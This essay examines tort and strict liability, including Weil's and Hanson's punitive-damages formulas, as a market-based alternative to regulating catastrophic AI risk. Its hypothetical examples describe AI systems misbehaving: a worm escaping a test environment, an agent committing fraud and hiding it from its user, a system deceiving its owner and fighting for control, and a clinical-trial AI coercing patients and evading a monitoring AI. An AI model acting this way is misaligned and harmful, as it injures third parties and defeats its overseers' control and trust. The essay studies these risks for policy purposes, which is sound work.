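# Tort liability for catastrophic AI harm as a free-market alternative to regulation

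## What tort law does and why it appeals to free-market readers

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Most lawsuits over car crashes, surgical errors, defective products and assaults are tort suits. Several legal scholars now propose applying tort law to artificial intelligence. Companies that build AI systems would pay for the harm those systems cause, and the prospect of paying would make them careful. The main alternative is ex ante regulation, meaning rules or approvals that bind a company before any harm occurs. Some of these scholars write for readers who favor free markets and distrust government agencies, and propose the courts as a substitute for a new regulator.

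American tort law is mostly state law. It is also mostly common law, which judges develop by deciding cases, though legislatures can change it by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists three purposes: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring harmful conduct, and punishing those who engage in it. The proposals for AI liability rely most on deterrence.

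A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare calls contracts "the law of deals" and torts "the law of duties." In the Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball says that for a long time contracts settled most questions of liability and tort law covered only what they left out. But a contract protects the people who signed it. Unlike a business that buys an AI system, a stranger whose bank account the system empties has no chance to bargain over the terms.

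### How a lawsuit works

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers at an AI company test a new model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and causes extensive property damage. Suppose it ruins the equipment of a small clinic, and the clinic sues for negligence. This is the most common kind of tort claim, and it requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

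The clinic must first show that the company owed it a duty. This is usually easy, because everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to people whose bodies or property they foreseeably put at risk. The clinic must then show breach, meaning that the company fell short of that duty, perhaps by running the test on poorly isolated machines. Courts listen to experts on breach and treat a departure from the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness.

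The clinic must then prove causation, by showing that the damage would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is direct enough that the company could reasonably have anticipated this kind of injury. Finally, the clinic must have suffered an injury that courts recognize, such as ruined equipment. A business that lost revenue but suffered no property damage would have a harder time, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses.

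In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an April 2024 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked the law professor Gabriel Weil how much of this the jury decides. Weil answered that, roughly, judges resolve questions of law and juries resolve questions of fact. The judge says what the duty is, and the jury decides whether the company breached it and how much money the clinic should get. The judge can throw out a result that no reasonable jury could have reached, but juries otherwise have wide discretion. They work from plain instructions. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ketan Ramakrishnan, quotes California's in full. It tells jurors to decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation, and doesn't mention engineering or economics.

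If the clinic wins, it collects compensatory damages, money meant to make up for the harm it suffered. In the Congressional Research Service's example, someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbor's property owes the neighbor $3,000. In other cases, compensation may also include a sum for pain and suffering, which juries have to estimate. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish or deter, are much harder to get. The plaintiff, the person suing, generally has to show malice or recklessness, the judge decides whether punitive damages are available at all, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensatory award.

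Most plaintiffs with viable claims settle before a final judgment, and the few cases that reach one can take years or even decades, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Much of the law's influence on a company therefore comes from what its lawyers expect a court would do.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. The defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil uses the standard examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in the magazine Noema: rubble from a dynamite blast hits a passerby, or a pet tiger bites off a neighbor's hand. Ball's example in Hyperdimensional is a dog that slips through a well-built fence and damages a neighbor's car.

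Courts reserve strict liability for a few kinds of case. The most relevant to the AI debate is the abnormally dangerous activity, which carries serious risk even when done with care. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care would reduce it, how much the activity is worth to society, and how common it is in the community. Ramakrishnan notes that the Third Restatement, the most recent edition of an influential summary of American tort law, goes further and excludes any activity in common use. Because driving is common, drivers are liable only for negligence, while blasters, whose work is unusual, are liable for the harm they cause even when they take reasonable care.

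The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much people engage in risky activities. If a man runs someone over in his SUV, Weil writes, a court applying negligence asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk. It does not ask whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In economists' terms, negligence governs his level of care but not his level of activity. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer road to the grocery store because it is prettier. Hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that road. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for anyone he hit along it, so he would choose it only when the view was worth the extra danger.

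Ramakrishnan thinks Weil overstates this point. Courts sometimes find it negligent to carry on an activity at all, and he cites Lord Reid, a British judge, who wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Social custom excuses the scenic drive, but it does not excuse a company that releases an AI model it knows might behave dangerously. That seems right, but the plaintiff in a negligence case still has to persuade a court that the activity itself was negligent. On Ramakrishnan's reading of existing law, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

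### Why paying for harm should produce care

The economic argument for liability starts from externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction and so are not reflected in its price. When a company sells a customer an AI product that might injure a third person, then without liability, neither the company nor the customer has a financial reason to consider that risk. Liability makes the company pay for the injury, so the risk becomes one of its costs.

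An example with invented numbers shows how this is supposed to work. A blasting firm with $2 million in assets is offered a job near some houses. If rock flies, it will do $400,000 of damage, which the firm can pay in full. The firm can take no precautions, lay heavy mats over the charge, or lay the mats and also use smaller charges, which takes longer.

| Precaution | Cost to the firm | Chance of damage | Expected harm to neighbors | Total cost |
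|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Mats | $10,000 | 4% | $16,000 | $26,000 |
| Mats and smaller charges | $25,000 | 2% | $8,000 | $33,000 |

Expected harm is the chance of the damage multiplied by its size. Mats are the best choice for the firm and the neighbors together. Smaller charges would prevent another $8,000 of expected harm but cost an extra $15,000. A firm that never has to pay for damage considers only its own costs and buys no precautions. A strictly liable firm bears all the costs in the last column, so it buys the mats and nothing more, without an official requiring it to.

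Negligence leads to the same level of care in this example if the court picks mats as the reasonable precaution, because the firm lays them to avoid paying for accidents. But the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to take the job. If the job is worth $20,000 to the firm before any of these costs, the firm turns it down under strict liability, because mats and expected damages together come to $26,000. Under negligence it takes the job, spends $10,000 on mats, keeps the other $10,000 and leaves the neighbors with $16,000 of uncompensated expected harm. The combined result is a net loss of $6,000. An English court took the strict view in *Powell v. Fall*, an 1880 case that Ramakrishnan quotes. The court said that if the profit from a dangerous machine cannot cover the damage it does, its use "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed."

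This theory assumes that firms know the odds of harm, that victims sue, and that courts get the damages about right. The last assumption doesn't worry Weil much. He told Filan that jury awards can vary unpredictably as long as they aren't systematically biased in one direction, because a company responds to the award it expects on average. He thinks liability works well for concentrated harm, as when a car hits a pedestrian, but badly for exhaust fumes, which do a little harm to a great many people, few of whom would ever sue. For that kind of harm, he would consider a tax instead.

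### The free-market preference for courts

The free-market audience for these ideas is a loose group of libertarian and conservative policy institutes, economists who doubt that officials can plan an industry, and legislators who would rather not create another agency. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, is a recent statement of their outlook. Dickinson offers "a defense of doing less" and proposes no new liability rule for AI. He argues that the general law of torts, contracts and crimes already covers fraud and injury, whatever machine is involved. He also argues that, from the printing press to the chatbot, people have marveled at a new technology, then feared it, then rushed to pass laws about it, and that these laws have often aged badly.

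Dickinson draws throughout on an older tradition. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995), recommended a system of private property, free contract and redress for those wrongfully deprived of either, and called it "the only one that in practice can offer permanence and stability." The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument in 1945, that good decisions depend on facts about particular times and places that no lawmaker can gather. A legislature that tries to write detailed rules is therefore mostly guessing. A court does not have to guess as far ahead, because it rules after something has gone wrong, on evidence about that one event, and later courts can extend or narrow its ruling. This is attractive for a technology that changes every few months, and not only to libertarians. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who would choose regulation over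 tort law if they had to pick one, also count the adaptability of courts as an advantage.

Tort law also lets a company develop and release a powerful AI system without first getting an official's approval, as a licensing regime would require, but holds the company answerable for the results. The policy writer Adam Thierer calls this freedom "permissionless innovation." He and Dickinson object that precautionary rules let fear of hypothetical worst cases guide policy. Another attraction is that a tort defendant pays only for harm that somebody has proved. Careful and careless firms alike bear the cost of complying with a regulation, whereas a firm that injures nobody should owe no damages, though it may still have to pay lawyers to fight a weak claim.

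Tort law also appeals to readers who distrust regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Dickinson expects the same in AI, with the largest technology companies helping to write rules that then protect them from smaller rivals. Judges and juries across fifty states are harder to lobby than a single agency, but Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that industry groups have long worked to change tort law through legislatures.

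These reasons do not all favor the same kind of tort law. Someone who values courts because their rules are stable may be uneasy about proposals that courts extend strict liability to a new industry, and many free-market writers already distrust modern tort litigation. A reader can prefer tort law as a method of making law without favoring any particular amount of liability.

### Harms that no award can reach

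All of this depends on the defendant being able to pay. The blasting firm could pay its $400,000 bill because it had $2 million. The harms that worry people most about advanced AI would be far larger, and Weil, who wants to rely mainly on liability, acknowledges the difficulty. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and most of the award would go unpaid. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger the disaster gets. Victims also couldn't sue if a catastrophe left no working courts or caused human extinction.

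## The argument for strict liability instead of rules set in advance

Weil would address this difficulty by enlarging punitive damages. If a company's AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the company would pay for the larger risk as well. This is the most contested part of his plan. It rests on a more general argument that strict liability suits AI better than rules written beforehand, whatever the size of the harm.

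### Disagreement about the size of the risk

People who study AI disagree widely about how dangerous it is. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a July 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Weil described a range of views from that of the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is almost certain to cause human extinction, to that of the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers such risks negligible. A strict safety rule costs money from the day it takes effect, whether or not the danger is real, so legislators need broad agreement that the danger justifies the cost. An approval system, like the one for prescription drugs, needs officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that liability needs neither, because what a company pays depends on how much harm its systems do.

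Suppose three legislators are considering a rule that would cost a developer $5 million and prevent a $1 billion accident. The first puts the chance of the accident at one in ten, which makes the expected harm $100 million. The second puts it at one in a thousand, or $1 million in expected harm, and the third at one in a million, or $1,000. Only the first thinks the rule is worth its cost. But all three could vote to make the developer pay for the accident if it happens. Even the third, who expects that law to cost the developer about $1,000, has little reason to oppose it.

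This is a good argument, but it does not settle all of the disagreement. The third legislator might worry about mistaken verdicts and legal fees. More seriously, a developer responds to its own estimate of the risk, which may be too low. When Filan raised this problem, Weil conceded that the threat of damages would be less of a deterrent to a company like Meta, whose scientist Yann LeCun did not believe in extinction risk. He would therefore also require developers to buy liability insurance, which would give a more cautious company, the insurer, a say in the decision.

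The same disagreement would arise in court, because a judge would have to be persuaded of the danger before treating AI development as abnormally dangerous. Weil told Filan that courts have not been persuaded yet. A jury setting the punitive damages Weil proposes would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. That would be hard, but easier than a regulator's task because, as Weil argues, the jury would be studying one system after it had failed, whereas a regulator has to judge many systems before any of them has.

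### What the companies know

Weil (2024) also argues, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, that the people who know most about making advanced AI safe mostly work for the companies that build it. He doubts that the government could hire enough of them, because of its pay scales and culture. He says even these experts don't know how to make a system of any given capability safe, whereas regulators do know how to make a nuclear plant safe. He thinks no set of rules for AI would be enough, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability.

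Rules also give a company little reason to do more than they require. A strictly liable company, like the blasting firm, has reason to take any precaution that pays for itself, including precautions no regulator has thought of. Weil describes a company that submits a new model to an outside evaluator, who reports that it has dangerous abilities and may not be aligned with the goals its makers intended. The company could cheaply train away the particular fault the evaluator found, which might get the model through the next test, or it could do slower, more expensive work on the underlying problem. Weil wants employees who favor the expensive option to be able to tell their managers that it protects profits.

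However, Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks. This matters a great deal if companies hold most of the knowledge.

### Strangers, customers and misuse

A customer hurt by an AI product can switch to a competitor, and the fear of losing customers gives the developer some reason to be careful. People who never used the product can't put that pressure on the developer, so Weil wants strict liability mainly for harm to them, and mainly where the system did something its user did not want.

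Weil's standard example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it gives the user fake invoices to hide this. The user was careful, so the victims would lose a negligence suit against the user. They might also lose against the developer, because they may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped the agent. Weil thinks the developer should pay, and a Rhode Island bill he helped design would require it to.

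Weil would not hold AI companies strictly liable for all the harm they cause. When the Cognitive Revolution's host asked about the lawsuit over a young user of the chatbot service Character.AI who died by suicide, Weil said that ordinary negligence law was basically adequate for harm to users. He would not make the maker of a self-driving car pay for every crash, because human drivers don't have to, and a tougher standard for machines could slow the spread of a safer technology. For deliberate misuse, he would first compare the risks of releasing a system with its benefits to the public. If the benefits were larger and hard to separate from the risks, the developer would owe only reasonable care.

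### Why negligence is too narrow

Weil expects courts to treat AI companies much as they treat the SUV driver. They would look for an established safety technique that the company skipped and that would have prevented the injury, but would be unlikely to consider whether the company should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. In his February 2024 summary for the forum LessWrong, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he writes that under current law, declining to build or deploy a system does not count as a reasonable precaution.

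Yet Weil most wants to influence the decision to build or release. He would like a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to wait six months for better tools to inspect its model. But he thinks a plaintiff who argued that the company should have waited would probably lose. In his Noema essay, he imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests before a release, and someone then gets around the model's safeguards and uses it for a massive internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Ramakrishnan, who reads negligence more broadly, disagrees with him on this point.

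American law already has a kind of strict liability for defective products, but Weil expects little from it. Courts usually treat software as a service, which puts it outside these rules. Even where the rules apply, liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects, such as bad brakes on one car in a million. A misbehaving AI system is more likely to have a design defect. The victim then has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is impossible if nobody knows how to build a safe version.

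The remaining option is the law of abnormally dangerous activities. Weil thinks courts could extend it to the most advanced AI systems without breaking with precedent, but expects most judges to find it strange to put software in the same category as dynamite. If courts did extend it, they would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

Weil would rather have legislatures act first, because courts can't announce their policies in advance and companies may make the most important decisions before the first cases are over. He warns readers not to mistake his case for "an argument for judge-made law." The strict liability he prefers would come from a statute, whereas some free-market readers like tort law because judges develop it slowly, case by case.

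Weil says strict liability would discourage an AI project only when its expected harm was close to its expected benefit, which is when society should want the developer to hesitate. Some AI work also benefits people who never pay for it, and the developer can't use those benefits to cover its damages. Weil would subsidize that work directly. He argues that letting developers leave their victims uncompensated is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one.

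### Hanson's route from skepticism

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar proposal in his blog post *Foom Liability*, though he says he is less worried than some people about extreme disasters in the near term. He doesn't want policy to depend on his own estimate of the risk or on anyone else's, so he looks for one that would help a great deal if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low.

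"Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway, in which an AI system assigned to improve itself finds a huge, secret improvement and quickly becomes better at almost everything. Its values change along the way, its owners fail to notice or act, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson argues that because so many things have to go wrong together for this to happen, partial versions should be far more common, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails, or one that escapes but can't do lasting damage. If owners had to pay heavily for these near misses, and more for the closer ones, they would also work to avoid the full disaster.

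Hanson would make the liability strict because nobody can yet say how much care is enough. He would also require insurance and add extra damages that grow with the number of warning signs in the case. If the runaway scenario is a fantasy, the warning signs should rarely appear and the extra damages would cost the industry very little. Insurance would cost something either way, though premiums should be low if insurers also doubt the scenario.

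The proposal depends on near misses being common, and Hanson's only support for that is the complexity of the story. A system capable enough to succeed on its first attempt would give no warning. Still, Hanson added a comment from Yudkowsky, who said he could see the rule "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide. Worldwide enforcement is a large condition, but the two rarely find any common ground on AI policy.

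### Why not a tax?

Economists often recommend taxing an externality, and Weil used to advocate a carbon tax. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can measure emissions and charge for each ton. Lawsuits over climate damage would work badly, because a family whose house floods in a hurricane can't trace the damage to any particular driver or power plant. Weil thinks AI is different because nobody can measure in advance how much risk a particular system adds, but the victim of an accident can often identify the system that caused it.

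Two companies might train models with the same amount of computing power but take different levels of care. If the careful company's model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion accident and the careless company's has a one in 1,000 chance, their expected harms are $100,000 and $1 million. A tax on computing power would charge both companies the same, but under strict liability the careless one should expect to pay ten times as much. Weil calls this a "misalignment tax." He adds that if officials could measure each system's risk accurately enough to tax it properly, they might as well decide directly which systems to allow.

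He admits that AI harm is not perfectly traceable, as his own example of the fraudulent business shows. People who lose money to a system that hides what it did may never learn that an AI was involved. Even if they find out, one company may have trained the model, a second adapted it and a third sold it. Weil told Filan that the victim could potentially sue all three. In many states, the victim could collect the whole award from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the others. The comparison still seems right for a crash, a hack or a poisoning, but small losses spread over many people would raise the same problem as exhaust fumes.

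### Two audiences

Weil has mostly made this case to people who already worry about AI. His original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the premise that most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. For LessWrong readers, he presents liability as a way to get companies to invest more in alignment and move more slowly. A student AI safety group co-sponsored a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College.

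The arguments about disagreement and expertise suit free-market readers better because they assume that officials know little and that companies respond to prices. Weil told the Cognitive Revolution that liability is a "small government way" of handling AI risk and should appeal to libertarians and Republicans. He said he would be particularly excited to work with a Republican legislator in a red state.

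Few essays seem to make the case directly to conservatives or libertarians. One is Mind Matters' *Let’s Apply Existing Laws to Regulate AI* (2023), by Richard Stevens, a lawyer at the Discovery Institute. Stevens takes up a suggestion by the engineer Robert Marks that a simple law making companies responsible for what their AI does would be better than a bigger government. He gives the traditional reasons for product liability, which are that the maker can test the product, warn users and buy insurance, while the user can do little. But he doesn't discuss catastrophe. His examples are a chatbot that defamed a law professor and a voice assistant that told a child to touch a penny to a live plug. He also relies partly on the product liability rules that Weil considers too weak.

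Weil's two messages are compatible because liability would slow AI down a lot if AI is very dangerous and hardly at all if it is safe. But people who support liability for opposite reasons expect opposite results, so some of them will be disappointed.

### The limits Weil concedes

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, says he is probably as optimistic about liability as anyone, but lists several problems it can't solve. One is that safety research is a public good. Once a company discovers a useful technique, its rivals can copy it without paying, so companies will do too little research even if they have to pay for every accident. As remedies, he suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy.

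Other harms are too diffuse or too indirect for a lawsuit. Nobody could realistically sue over an election distorted by AI-generated misinformation. Or suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a product that injures someone. Meta made the injury more likely, but no court would hold it responsible. Weil thinks this may justify some direct regulation of openly released models.

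Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability. They would still be liable for injuring Americans, but an American judgment would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States. Treaties could require countries to enforce each other's judgments, though Weil doubts this is feasible between the United States and China. Governments are often immune from suit, and officials care more about politics than damages. Liability would therefore be much less effective if a government took over the leading AI companies.

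Finally, some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first. Weil told the Cognitive Revolution that for these he would want a regulator whose main job was to decide how much insurance each developer must carry. The regulator could also ask a court to block a system if liability and insurance were not enough. He also supports basic testing and transparency rules, so he wants liability to be the center of AI policy, supplemented by some regulation. He thinks the power to block systems would be very difficult to get through a legislature, and he is not optimistic if the world turns out to need it.

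## How punitive damages would cover catastrophes that never reach court

Weil wants developers to pay for catastrophes in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. When an AI system does limited harm and the victims sue, the court would award them compensation plus punitive damages. To set the punitive damages, it would multiply the size of each catastrophe the system could have caused by the chance that it would have happened, and add up the results. The prospect of such awards would give developers a reason to guard against disasters too large for them to compensate.

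### The rule for harms that go unpaid

Economists already recommend punitive damages for a related problem. Many people who cause harm never pay, because nobody traces the harm to them or nobody sues. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra money makes up for the cases in which the injurer pays nothing. If a company pays for only a quarter of the harm it causes, the court should multiply the damages by four.

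*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) describes a firm with a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, so the expected harm is $60,000. The firm could change its operations to limit the damage to $5 million, which would reduce the expected harm to $50,000. The change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But if the firm has only a 25% chance of having to pay after a leak, the change lowers its expected liability by just $2,500, from $15,000 to $12,500, so the firm would refuse to spend $5,000 on it. Multiplying the damages by four restores the full $10,000 incentive.

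Craswell traces the rule back to the 18th century but thinks lawyers rely on it too much. The rule assumes that a firm's chance of paying stays the same however the firm behaves, whereas serious offenders are usually more likely to pay than marginal ones. Suppose the change also lowers the firm's chance of paying from 25% to 20%. If the court still multiplies damages by four, the firm saves $20,000 by making a change worth only $10,000 to society. A court could avoid this by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant, but few legal systems, if any, do that.

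AI developers would escape payment for a different reason, which is that nobody could collect the award after a catastrophe, even if everyone knew which company caused it. The catastrophe is also a different and much larger event than the one in court, so a court can't calculate its harm by multiplying the plaintiffs' damages and needs some other way to estimate what might have happened.

### Hanson's formula

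Hanson would calculate the damages from features of the accident itself. The formula in *Foom Liability* is

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages that the AI system's owner owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers would choose M and F. M is an amount of money above zero, so a close call that hurt hardly anyone would still be expensive. F is a number above one. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

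- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owner

Suppose that H and M are $10 million each. The table shows the damages for two possible values of F.

| Conditions met (N) | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
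|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $80 million | $180 million |
| 4 | $320 million | $1.62 billion |
| 6 | $1.28 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 8 | $5.12 billion | $131 billion |

When F is 3, every extra condition triples the damages. Hanson doesn't recommend values for M or F. He says that people who agreed on the general approach could then argue about the numbers. The table shows how much their choice would matter, since lowering F from 3 to 2 reduces the largest award by about 96%.

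Some of the conditions are also ordinary. A general-purpose AI agent that made a bookkeeping mistake causing $10 million of harm might meet two of them, because it acted as an agent and could do a wide range of tasks. With F at 3, its owner would then owe $180 million. Hanson wanted a policy that would cost little if the runaway scenario turned out to be a fantasy, but his formula might be expensive even then.

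### Weil's formula

Weil would have the jury estimate the catastrophic risk directly. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system they trust to monitor it.

In Weil's example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected damage from that risk is $2 billion, which the participants would split as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

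The participants split the $2 billion equally because their injuries were the same. For other cases, Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a forum post that quotes a draft of his law review article. Ramakrishnan lists that article as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, under the new title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The formula is

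S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive damages one plaintiff receives. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, which was $2 billion in the clinical trial. This N is different from Hanson's N. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total payable harm expected from the system.

EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If the precautions needed to halve the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the chance of a catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would reduce that chance by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Economists call this kind of ratio an elasticity. EA is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

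For example, suppose that half of the $10 million of harm came from deceiving patients, with an elasticity of 1, and half from ordinary billing errors, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the people billed incorrectly would share about $333 million. If the developer had fixed only the billing software, it would have owed less compensation but the same $2 billion in punitive damages, which would fall only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe.

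Weil included the elasticities for this reason. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agreed that liability could otherwise lead companies to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the danger. But the elasticities only affect how the plaintiffs divide the money. If billing errors were the only harm, EP and EA would be equal and cancel out. The people with wrong bills would then collect the whole $2 billion, even though their case had little to do with a catastrophe. And a developer that prevented every accident it could pay for would owe no punitive damages, however dangerous its system was.

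The clinical trial figures also leave out the chance that the smaller accident never happens, in which case the developer doesn't owe the $2 billion. If that accident had a one in ten chance, the developer expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk when it deployed the system. To correct this, the jury would have to divide the $2 billion by one tenth and award $20 billion, which is Polinsky and Shavell's rule again. Weil's formula makes this correction if CT means the payable harm that someone would have predicted before deployment. But he suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction.

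### An $81 billion example

In an example Weil gave Filan, the chance that a system kills a million people is one in 10,000, and the chance that it wipes out humanity is one in a million. Filan said that American regulatory agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, and one ten-thousandth of that is $1 billion. The deaths of all 8 billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss, and one millionth of that is $80 billion. The developer would therefore owe $81 billion in punitive damages, spread over all the cases in which the system did compensable harm.

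Almost 99% of this comes from the chance of extinction, which is the number people disagree about most. A juror who thought the chance was one in a billion would reduce the extinction part from $80 billion to $80 million. A juror who also counted the people who would never be born could make it far larger. The dollar value placed on each life matters less. Weil said that tort awards for a death tend to be somewhat lower than the agencies' figure because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it, and he would like courts to change that too.

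The court would also have to decide which catastrophes are too large to pay for, since compensatory damages already cover smaller ones. Weil's paper used a threshold of $1 trillion, but he told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it by buying more coverage. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, punitive damages would cover only the risk of harms above $100 billion. An $81 billion award might be more than some developers could pay.

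### Whether juries could do the arithmetic

According to Weil, Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that it would limit them much, because several of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury would have to decide, for example, whether a system that improved itself a little counts as self-improving. He also finds it arbitrary to give all the conditions equal weight and to raise F to the power of their number. The conditions do at least concern things that happened, such as whether the system stole property. Weil's formula measures what a court should care about, but most of it concerns events that did not occur, and he admits that its inputs are very hard to estimate.

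He suggests that safety researchers could estimate N by testing the system. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, some tests would measure whether it was capable of doing so, and others would measure how likely it was to do so if it could. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a system could design a biological weapon and a 1% chance that it would do so if it could, the combined chance is 0.1%. If the weapon would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum for N, because the tests would miss any danger that nobody had thought of.

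It isn't clear how much the jury should learn from the accident itself. In his draft article, Weil writes that the researchers should not raise or lower their estimates because the accident happened. The developer didn't know the accident would happen when it chose to deploy the system, and a jury is supposed to judge the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have seen. Yet he also says juries have an advantage over regulators because they have seen the system fail. He told Filan that the accident can be evidence of what the developer should have known, as long as the jury doesn't read too much into it. That legal distinction is fair, but jurors would find it difficult to apply.

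Focusing on the developer's information also makes Ramakrishnan's warning about investigation more serious. If a developer's own tests show a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the plaintiffs will show those tests to the jury. Weil would also count information the developer should have had, which makes ignorance less useful. But a plaintiff would find it harder to prove what a missing test would have shown.

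Weil argues that juries can handle estimates of AI risk. They already put a dollar value on pain and suffering, which is also hard to quantify, and experts for both sides would testify about the risk, as they do in other technical cases. He expects errors in individual verdicts to average out. He also argues that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a regulator would need one to decide how strict to be.

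That last answer fails if juries repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter 1999) describes punishment as one way courts express anger and indignation. Jurors who have just heard how a machine tricked sick people into a dangerous experiment may be too angry to calculate an expected value. Excessive awards would matter more under strict liability than under negligence. As Craswell explains, if defendants can avoid liability by meeting a clear standard of care, even an enormous penalty won't make them too cautious. Under strict liability they can't avoid it, so the penalty has to be the right size. Juries could also set awards too low if most jurors find human extinction too far-fetched to take seriously.

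As a compromise, Filan suggested that researchers find a simple formula that roughly matched Weil's results and left juries little to decide. Weil liked the idea but said the technical work wasn't advanced enough yet. Filan compared such formulas to mandatory minimum sentences, which he suspected judges dislike. Weil replied that anything as crude as a fixed minimum for each offense probably wouldn't work for AI risk.

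### Malice and the Constitution

Even a jury that estimated the risk perfectly could not award these damages under current law. *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages* (Diamond, 1997) states the usual rule that courts should award punitive damages only for outrageous behavior. An accident does not qualify, even if negligence caused it. Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely prove malice or recklessness by an AI developer. The company in the clinical trial example presumably thought its system was safe.

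Weil replies that the requirement makes little sense if punitive damages are meant to deter. Calandrillo (2012) likewise finds no justification for requiring morally reprehensible or intentional conduct. He argues that courts should award punitive damages whenever a defendant has previously escaped liability, whether by design or by luck. He also thinks that very large awards for merely offensive behavior can deter too much, so his argument would reduce some punitive damages and increase others. Polinsky and Shavell also see a conflict between deterrence and the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the defendant was.

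The Constitution is a more serious obstacle. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court threw out a $2 million punitive award because the plaintiff, who had been sold a repainted car as new, had lost only $4,000. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional.

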